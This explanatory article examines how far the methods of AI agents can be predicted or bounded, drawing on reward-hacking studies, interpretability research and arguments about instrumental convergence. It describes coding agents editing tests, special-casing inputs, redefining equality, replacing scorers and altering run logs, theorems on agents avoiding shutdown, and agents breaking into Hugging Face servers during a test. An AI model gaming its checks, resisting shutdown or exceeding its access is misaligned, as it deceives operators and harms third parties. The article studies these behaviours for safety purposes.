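# Predicting and bounding the methods of capable AI systems whose computation is poorly understood

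## Methods, goals and what counts as a prediction

Method prediction means predicting, before an AI system runs, how it will pursue a goal it has been given. This is needed because an operator describes an outcome and the system works out the steps, some of which may be ones the operator would never have approved. "Method" covers everything the system does on the way to the goal, including side actions that the goal does not mention. An engineer can work out an ordinary program's method by reading its source code. A neural network has no equivalent code to read because its behaviour comes from training on data, and researchers can so far explain only fragments of what a large network computes.

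### A coding agent and a failing test suite

A coding agent is a language model (a neural network that continues text) with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. An operator might give it a software project in which several automated tests fail and tell it to make them pass. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value.

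The operator expects a repair, but the instruction covers only the tests, so the agent can satisfy it in other ways. It can write special cases that return the expected values for the test inputs and leave the program broken for every other input. It can edit or delete the tests. Or it can look for the original developers' fix in the project's version history or on the internet. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by a method that the score's designers did not intend.

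In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) ran an automated review of the recorded runs of one of its own models on tasks of this sort. The team found code that overfitted the visible tests in 30 percent of the runs, searches through the project's history in 21 percent, and tampering with the tests' expected answers in just under 4 percent. These behaviours could serve as shortcuts, but a developer might also search a project's history for innocent reasons, so the figures are not rates of cheating. The shortcuts did not always help. The pass rate was 60 percent overall, 41 percent for runs in which the model interfered with the test machinery, and 72 percent for runs in which it retrieved an existing solution.

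A pass rate does not show which of these methods a model used, even when every pass is known to be illegitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rewrote the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, told models to follow the specification, and counted every pass as a cheat. On one set of multi-file tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent, but their methods differed. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79 percent of their cheating. GPT-5 used four methods, each accounting for more than 14 percent of its cheating: editing tests, special-casing, redefining equality so that every comparison came out true, and keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input could yield different answers. An operator who knew only the cheating rate would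 not have known what to look for in the files.

### Exact actions, kinds of method, exclusions

The most specific prediction names the exact actions, such as that the agent will open this file, change that line, run the tests and stop. An operator authorising an irreversible step, such as a command on a live customer database, needs this much detail because one wrong argument in the command can do the damage. A single departure from the forecast refutes it, and over a long run at least one is very likely. If an observer could predict each next action correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, the probability of predicting all 50 actions in a run correctly would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent.

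For most purposes, it is enough to predict the kind of method an AI system will use. "The agent will repair the code" doesn't specify which files it will edit or in what order, but it helps the operator decide whether to accept a passing result and how closely someone should review it. The test score alone can't refute this prediction, but a second set of tests that the agent never sees can help. *SpecBench* (2026) uses such tests on 30 programming tasks, ranging from parsers for a common data format to operating system kernels. The visible tests check single features, the hidden tests check realistic uses that combine features, and the gap between the two results measures reward hacking.

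A wide gap is evidence against the prediction of a repair, but not proof, because an honest but shallow repair can also fail the hidden tests. An agent can also pass every hidden test without making its own repair, by copying the developers' published fix. As the Qwen Team points out, tests check the final state of the project, not how the agent got there. To check a prediction about the kind of method, someone therefore has to read the record of the run and sort it into categories, preferably ones fixed before the run. Zhong and colleagues used another language model to do the sorting, which adds a source of error.

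The least demanding kind of prediction is an exclusion, in which the forecaster predicts only that the agent will not do a particular thing, such as edit the tests. An operator needs this kind of prediction when deciding which permissions to grant or whether to leave the agent unattended overnight. There may be a dozen acceptable repairs, and the operator has no reason to care which one the agent picks. A single run in which the agent edits a test refutes the exclusion, provided that the record shows the edit and someone checks it, but no number of clean runs can prove the exclusion true. An exclusion also covers only the methods it names, so an agent could still cheat without editing the tests, for example by redefining equality.

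These predictions range in content from strong to weak. Anyone who knows the exact actions also knows the kind of method, and anyone who knows the full set of methods in a run knows which ones it leaves out. But an exclusion, the weakest prediction about a single run, can be the hardest to support, because operators usually want it to hold over every run, and there may be thousands. A forecast of the kind of method can be useful if it is right most of the time. A reviewer can plan around an agent that repairs the code nine times in ten, but nobody should run one that deletes customer data one time in ten.

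### Predictions and bounds

An operator can have two different grounds for claiming that an agent will not edit the tests. The operator may know something about the agent from its past runs, its stated reasoning or an inspection of its internals. Or the operator may have made the test files read-only. In the second case the claim expresses a bound, which is a limit on which methods can occur, or how often, that holds even if nobody knows which method the system will choose.

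Zhong and colleagues tried this restriction. Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, but models could still special-case the tests or redefine equality. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the solvable versions of the tasks. So a bound can reduce the useful work a system does, and it doesn't predict which of the remaining methods the system will use.

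Even a firmly worded instruction does not bound a model's methods. The models in these experiments were explicitly told not to modify the tests, yet the Claude models cheated mainly by modifying them. Wording did affect how often models cheated. On a set of simpler single-file problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is valuable to an operator, but it shows only how one model responded to one prompt on one set of tasks.

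After the Qwen Team filtered out badly specified tasks and added monitoring of the model's behaviour during runs, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent across three variants of a standard coding benchmark. To treat 0.56 percent, or any measured rate, as a bound, someone would have to argue that the rate cannot rise on other tasks or after further training.

Bounds rest on assumptions too. A read-only file stays unmodified only if the permission system works and the agent cannot change its own permissions. Engineers wrote the permission system and can check it, which they cannot do with the neural network. Still, it is easier to check that one barrier holds than to know that the agent has no way around it. The Qwen Team had already deleted later changes from the project histories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it, but found these measures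 insufficient on their own because improving models may still discover shortcuts that people did not anticipate.

### What happens when the agent runs

A language model is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates every list by adding to its numbers. One component of the layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and another transforms each list separately. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, differ with each input.

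The stack's final output is a probability for every possible next token. A surrounding program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A model writes everything this way, including its chain of thought, which is the text that many models produce while working on a problem, before giving a final answer or taking the next action.

Models first learn to continue existing text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts at many tasks and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score commonly comes from tests. The Qwen Team takes a real repair from GitHub, separates the code change from its tests, and restores the project to its broken state. It then rewards the model if its own attempt passes the tests. If the model passes by writing a special case for the tested inputs,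 training reinforces that habit just as it would reinforce repairing the code.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system with a language model at its core, plus tools, memory and a loop of action and feedback. When the model writes a command, the surrounding program executes it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, perhaps hundreds of times for one task. The agent's method is this whole sequence, which depends on what the tools return as well as on the model. To predict the method, even someone with perfect knowledge of the model would need to know what the agent will find in the files.

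### Why having the weights is not enough

The developer of a model has every weight and can record every activation, but lacks an account of what the arithmetic is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how a model learns and leave what it learns to the training process. The developer can use the weights to calculate the next token, but that means running the model, so it doesn't provide a forecast before the run.

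Examining the network's numbers piece by piece also reveals little, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so labelling units one at a time produces a misleading inventory. The computation may also take a form nobody would guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

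Barez and colleagues recount how three teams tried to explain the algorithm that small networks learn when trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. The first team published an explanation, the second argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and the third showed that both explanations were incomplete. The task these networks learned has a clean mathematical description. A coding agent's model is vastly larger, and nobody has a comparable description of "fixing the bug".

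### Representation, mechanism and behaviour

Understanding a model can mean several kinds of knowledge. A researcher may know what a part represents, for example that a certain pattern of activations (a feature) appears whenever the agent is looking at a test file. A researcher may know how parts produce an output, such as how that pattern combines with others to make an edit command the likely next token. And a researcher may be able to predict what the model will do on untried inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition combines the last two kinds of knowledge. For method prediction it is better to separate them, because experiments show that researchers can have one without the other.

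Knowing what a pattern represents does not show that the network uses it, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. To show that the network uses the pattern, researchers have to intervene on it and check whether the output changes. Even understanding a mechanism does not guarantee that they can predict behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism that explains the behaviour on the researchers' examples may leave out backup pathways that become active on other inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that full understanding could let people anticipate behaviour on unfamiliar data, but concedes that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for current tools.

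Prediction can also succeed when the mechanism is unknown. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify every training example correctly either by checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they nested properly. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(". Models with certain internal patterns, measured on the familiar strings alone, usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Such patterns could predict the rule even when the network's implementation of it did not rely on them. The tasks were synthetic and the two candidate rules were known from the start, which is a much easier setting than a software project.

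*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead uses a language model's internal mechanisms to predict whether it will answer unfamiliar examples correctly. The procedure identifies the steps the model uses when it solves familiar examples correctly, then checks whether the same steps occur on the unfamiliar ones. The paper compares this procedure with existing methods on five tasks. Because it predicts correctness, the equivalent prediction for the coding agent would be closer to "the patch will work" than to "the agent will write the patch itself".

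A simple measure keeps claims of this sort honest. Barez and colleagues propose giving people an explanation, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen, and computing

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation).

A model's simulatability is how well an observer can predict its behaviour in this way when given an explanation. An explanation may accurately describe part of the network without improving the observer's predictions, because the observer could already guess the answer or because that part has little to do with the behaviour in question.

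Current methods explain only a fraction of a large model's behaviour, and most methods that trace a computation explain how the model arrived at one specific token. But the coding agent's choice between repairing and special-casing may build up over thousands of tokens and many tool calls. Zhu and colleagues describe how an error at one step can constrain the reasoning two steps later and cause a visible failure only several steps after that, so explaining each action separately does not explain the run. Sharkey and colleagues judge that proving mathematically that a large general system will always satisfy some nontrivial property is well beyond present interpretability.

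The same group says that accurate prediction in new situations is difficult, and arguably impossible, without understanding a system's internals. If it is impossible, nobody can accurately predict methods in new situations until the science is finished. But the parentheses experiment suggests that incomplete knowledge can sometimes be enough, and making a file read-only limits a system's methods without requiring any knowledge of the network. An operator has to find out how far methods can be predicted, or at least bounded, with only a partial understanding of how the system's parts produce its actions.

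## What the goal alone lets an operator predict

An operator who knows nothing about a system's internals still knows its goal, and can use it to predict the result confidently if the system is good at the task. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict the friend's turn at any junction, but he expects to reach the airport, and would expect to from any other starting point. He needs to believe only that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the roads.

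A reader who commented on the essay compared the driver to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because the thermostat keeps the temperature steady by adjusting the heating to the weather and the number of people in the room.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

As a forecaster becomes more confident that a chess program is strong, they become more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, calls this Vingean uncertainty. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of inventing characters smarter than their author.

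The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on the growing confidence about the result. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A 200-point advantage gives 0.76 and a 400-point advantage gives 0.91. At 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. On average, the stronger player should win at least 98 games in 100.

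The weaker player can make this forecast before the game without being able to predict the moves. A player who could predict them all in advance could also play them, and would then score far more than 0.01 per game. The formula doesn't describe how predictability changes from move to move. The weaker player tends to lose confidence when predicting individual moves, but even a beginner can often predict a grandmaster's reply when there is only one legal move or a queen can be safely recaptured.

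Vingean uncertainty also differs from simple ignorance. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for any chess position, how likely he thinks the former world champion Garry Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast of each next move is the same for both players, yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. Yudkowsky expects different results because he believes that Kasparov chooses moves because they lead to a win, and the list of probabilities leaves that out.

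Similarly, when a capable agent does something surprising, it may have found a way to reach the goal that the operator overlooked. But a chess rating summarises many games played under the same rules. An operator who gives an agent an unfamiliar task has no such record, so even their prediction of the result is less reliable.

### Side effects depend on the moves

The loser of a chess game has no reason to care which legal moves the winner used. An airport passenger does care whether the driver runs red lights, and a confident prediction of arrival leaves that open. Suppose an agent has two methods, each of which reaches the goal 99 percent of the time, and one of which always deletes customer data along the way. If the agent uses the destructive method in a share q of its runs, then

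P(goal reached) = 0.99(1 − q) + 0.99q = 0.99

P(data deleted) = q.

The operator can be nearly certain of success while knowing nothing about q.

Greater skill does not by itself lower q. A more capable agent has more methods available, and the goal gives it no reason to avoid the destructive one unless the goal penalizes data loss. Skill is also weaker evidence that the agent will produce a result the goal leaves out, such as a working program when the goal is only to pass tests.

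In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. Even if he is right, this does not give the probability that a trained system will take an unsafe path, because the system does not pick one at random. Training on human work could make it use ordinary methods far more often than their share of all possible methods would suggest. But that would be a fact about the system, which the operator could not learn from the goal.

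### When a person can list the options

An operator could try to predict side effects from the goal by listing every method that would achieve it and checking each one. Whether this is possible depends on the domain, the range of things the agent can do and affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when a person cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner within the game, but the beginner still knows that the program will not knock the board over.

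Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough for a person to learn to play perfectly. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and many of these are mirror images or rotations of one another. Against a person who plays perfectly, even a superhuman program can do no better than draw, provided it has no way to act outside the game. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that turned its own circuits into a radio transmitter and reached the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

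Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain rich when extra computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a search soon covers every possible game. A problem whose only solution is hidden among equally useless alternatives is not rich either, because a more capable agent might do no better than a person. A software project on a machine with a command line is rich, because the agent can write new programs and each one adds to what it can do next.

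In a rich domain, the forecaster may not recognise a solution when shown one. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century, who would understand how river water could cool a house but would not see why the air conditioner should work, because it relies on facts that nobody knew then. He calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. The forecaster would leave such a method off the list of possible methods even after somebody described it.

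An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than its operator. It may be worse overall and still search parts of the domain that people find hard to explore. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising programs involve agents like this. Ruling out strategies is also less effective when the operator's list of them is incomplete. According to Arbital, blocking particular strategies pushes a sufficiently capable agent towards the nearest one that remains open. Similarly, coding models that could no longer edit the tests could still special-case them.

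### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Vinge's principle is the claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy offers a proof of a similar claim about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. His conclusion is that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions such a system will take, even knowing its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

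1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The claim that nobody can predict every action "precisely and consistently" implies only that some predictions will fail. A forecaster could be right about 99 actions in 100 without contradicting it. The subtitle of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes this scope explicit by referring to the impossibility of accurately predicting "all actions". Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

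The third step is doubtful even for exact predictions. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle points out that someone could, in theory, predict the moves of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by working through its computations on paper. This would take too long to be feasible, and Arbital restricts the principle to prediction "without machine aid". But with a machine's help, a person can predict a system's exact decisions without being as smart as the system. The operator of an AI agent can do this by running a copy with the same inputs and the same random choices of tokens.

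Predicting decisions can also draw on different knowledge from making them. Someone who has seen a grandmaster's preparation may predict the first fifteen moves of a game but be unable to choose a good move in an unfamiliar position. To equal the grandmaster by copying, that person would need correct predictions for every position that might arise. So the proof can show, at most, that unaided people cannot exactly predict a system across a whole domain if it outperforms them throughout that domain. The definition of superintelligence that the proof needs excludes an agent that is better than its operator at some tasks and worse at others.

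The argument does not apply to predictions about the kind of method an agent will use, because they do not let anyone copy the agent. An operator can correctly predict that an agent will repair the code and still be unable to write the repair. The same is true of predictions that rule out a method. A weak player can predict that Kasparov will not make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn, but this does not let the weak player play as well as Kasparov.

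But knowing the goal lets an operator rule out only a narrow range of methods. The checkmate prediction is reliable because the weak player can see that the move would defeat Kasparov's goal. A prediction that he will not leave his queen open to capture is much less reliable, because he may have a reason for the sacrifice that the weak player cannot see. Operators mostly want to rule out methods that achieve the goal but do damage, as deleting a failing test might, and knowing the goal gives them no reason to expect that a system will avoid these.

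Yampolskiy quotes writers who think some things would be impossible at any level of intelligence. Michael Nielsen suggests that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities, and another passage gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. These limits are firm, but they seldom rule out the actions an operator worries about, such as deleting a database.

### Rice's theorem and a finite network

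Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever outputs a particular word, rather than properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No procedure can determine for every program whether it outputs the word "delete", because such a procedure could also be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can solve this problem. Given any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs the word exactly when P stops, so a procedure that determined whether it outputs "delete" could be used to determine whether P stops.

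This impossibility applies to a method that must work for all programs, including those that run forever. It does not rule out checking a particular program. For example, a program that only prints "hello" does not print "delete". A language model with fixed weights, a limited input length and a cap on the number of tokens it writes always stops, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input, follow every possible choice of token, and answer any question about its outputs.

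In practice, nobody could check a model's behavior on every possible input. If a model distinguishes 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible inputs of just 100 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Proofs can cover many inputs at once, but nobody can yet produce them for large general systems.

An infeasible check, unlike an impossible one, may become feasible if people restrict the inputs, ask a simpler question, or accept a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Rice's theorem is relevant again if the agent can write and run programs with unlimited time and memory, because a general check on the agent's effects would then have to cover everything those programs might do. A limit on running time removes that obstacle, though the check may still be far too large to carry out.

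Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of certain programs without running them. But he reports contrary evidence from Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. For some automata with no shortcut for predicting the details, they built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without tracking every cell. This shows that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not, though neural networks may not allow the same simplification.

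### Means that serve many goals

A goal may suggest likely methods even when nobody can list them all. Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence and listed self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. For example, an agent can't work on any task after it is switched off, and extra computing power helps with many tasks. If the argument is right, an operator can expect almost any capable agent to pursue some of these means.

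Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

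They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward after being there, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between staying in a state and moving permanently to one neighbouring state, that state's power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

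Turner and colleagues establish what optimal policies "tend" to do by taking a reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how often each action is optimal. For example, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward might be able to settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If the ten rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest reward in one tenth of the shuffles, so avoiding it is optimal in the other nine tenths. The theorem extends this counting to cycles of states and to uncertain transitions. It applies only when one set of options contains a copy of the other under some relabelling of the states.

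Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a state it cannot leave, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even if they are nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. The theorem about average reward predicts where the agent tends to end up, not how it gets there. In one of their examples, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

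The greater difficulty for predicting methods is that "most" gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, but developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. An operator who has assigned a particular goal needs to know whether that goal is in the nine tenths or the one tenth. The theorem supports a default expectation about the kind of method when the goal is unknown, but it does not give the rate at which a trained agent with a known goal will resist shutdown.

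### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources.

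Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if chance had set its desires. He assumes that every possible outcome has the same expected desirability, that the uncertainty about each is symmetrical, and that learning how much the agent wants one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Given any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other. A choice among three or more can still be biased. If desires for all outcomes follow the same normal distribution, the spread in an action's expected utility is proportional to

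‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if the agent takes action A. The quantity is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an action that could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. A wider spread makes an action more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst, so the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. The bias can be modest: in one illustration with three actions, the probabilities of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

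Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping present desires, at least in many simple decisions, and a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose, for example, an agent can each day either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is only a one in ten chance that the agent will take the first.

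This resembles the finding of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a general drive for survival or power. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards options that leave more choices later favours roulette, despite a one-in-six chance of death each time.

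Part of the disagreement is about what an agent can care about. Gallow points out that formal models, including the one Turner and colleagues use, often leave the agent's own choice out of the description of an outcome. A real agent might care about that choice. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to acquire resources. If outcomes do record the choice, Gallow proves that each of n actions has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen. That minimum is 25 percent for three actions and 12.5 percent for four. Under these assumptions, an operator who knows only that an agent is rational cannot rule out any of the actions.

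Gallow's positive results imply that some methods are more likely than others, but not that any one method is likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. The results also assume that the agent's desires are random, which Gallow grants for the sake of argument. He thinks it is fair to worry that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

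Other philosophers question further parts of the convergence argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to one of its goals. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts do not support his conclusion.

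To predict an agent's behavior, an operator needs to know how strong its tendencies are as well as what they are. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may also care somewhat about the people in other states. Similarly, an agent working on a long task may have some reason to keep its process running or acquire extra permissions, so these actions are worth looking for in its records. But the assigned goal doesn't determine how often the agent takes them, because that depends on how it weighs their benefits against delay and other drawbacks.

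## Listing the possible methods, and what such lists have missed

A goal can usually be achieved by more than one method, but an operator can use it to list candidates before the run, much as security engineers list the ways an intruder could reach a server. The operator includes any method that would achieve the goal or raise the score used to measure it, marks the unwanted ones, and asks what access, skill, time, and cooperation from people or other agents each would need.

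### A list for the coding agent

It helps to start from the score, which is more definite than the goal, and work through the steps that produce it. An agent can raise the number of passes by changing the program, the expected values, the comparison, the recorded results or the opinion of whoever reads them. Most of the entries below come from following these steps, and the rest come from asking where a finished answer might already exist.

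| Method | Wanted? | Access needed | Skill and time | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | Yes | The program's files | Enough to find the fault | None |
| Write special cases for the tested inputs | No | The program's files and a view of the tests | Little | None |
| Edit or delete tests or expected values | No | The test files | Little | None |
| Change the comparison or the scoring program | No | The place where scoring runs | Moderate | None |
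| Copy an existing fix | Depends on the operator | Project history or the internet | Little | None |
| Take the answers from the scorer | No | The scorer's files or memory | Moderate | None |
| Alter the record of the run | No | The logs | High | None |
| Break into another system that holds answers | No | A network connection and a flaw or password | High, perhaps days | Perhaps other agents |
| Persuade someone to accept a bad patch | No | A way to send messages | Moderate | The person persuaded |

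The operator can cross out a method only by naming something the method requires that the agent will not have. Making the tests read-only, for example, rules out only editing them. The operator should write the reason beside each crossed-out method, because reasons go out of date. "Too hard for it" may not be true of next month's model, and "no network" stops being true when a colleague opens a connection so that the agent can install software.

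Because of instrumental convergence, the list should also include actions that do not raise the score by themselves, such as gaining extra permissions.

### Early surprises

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects stories of unexpected methods from researchers who breed programs by keeping the best scorers in each generation and varying them at random. One system had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another case, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files and received full marks. Random variation found a method that today's coding agents also use, even though nothing in these systems represented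 what a test was for.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and her colleagues compiled a public list of examples of what they call specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells some of them. A boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. A simulated claw that people were training to grasp a ball hovered in front of it, so it looked to the person judging as if it had succeeded. Lists like this are a better starting point for forecasters than imagination alone. But people contribute cases that surprised them, so the lists leave out uneventful runs and don't show how often a method occurs.

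A surprising method can also be legitimate. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some professional commentators, but AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, the program's model of human play had put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. A list of every legal move would have included it, since a Go board has only 361 points, but an expert ranking the candidates would have put it near the bottom. Operators with a long list of methods can likewise miss one that is on it if they check only the entries a person would be likely to try.

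### What METR found in 2025

Reward hacking by language models is easier to count, because the same model can attempt the same task many times. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, ran on OpenAI's o3 and other models using programming and AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write fast code but instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. In others, it redefined equality or replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success. The table above includes all of these methods.

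The rate of reward hacking varied widely between tasks. METR found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included it. The models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have given them the idea of exploiting it and made that easier to do. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software surrounding the model was different, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the higher rate.

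Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added different instructions to one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to reward hack. The results, as Rogero reports them, were 80 percent with both the original prompt and a request not to cheat, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs each, the differences could easily be due to chance. None of the wordings worked as well as the stricter prompt that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on simpler problems.

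These counts are probably too low. METR tried two ways of finding candidates for human review in a set of runs by another model. One was to pick out suspiciously high scores, and the other was to have a language model read the transcripts. Together they found five genuine cases, three through high scores and four through the language model. Reviewers also had trouble deciding what counted. On one task, agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly assumed were available. METR classed these attempts as reward hacking even though they could not succeed.

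### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their chains of thought.

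In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents on 7 July. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against cyber misuse switched off.

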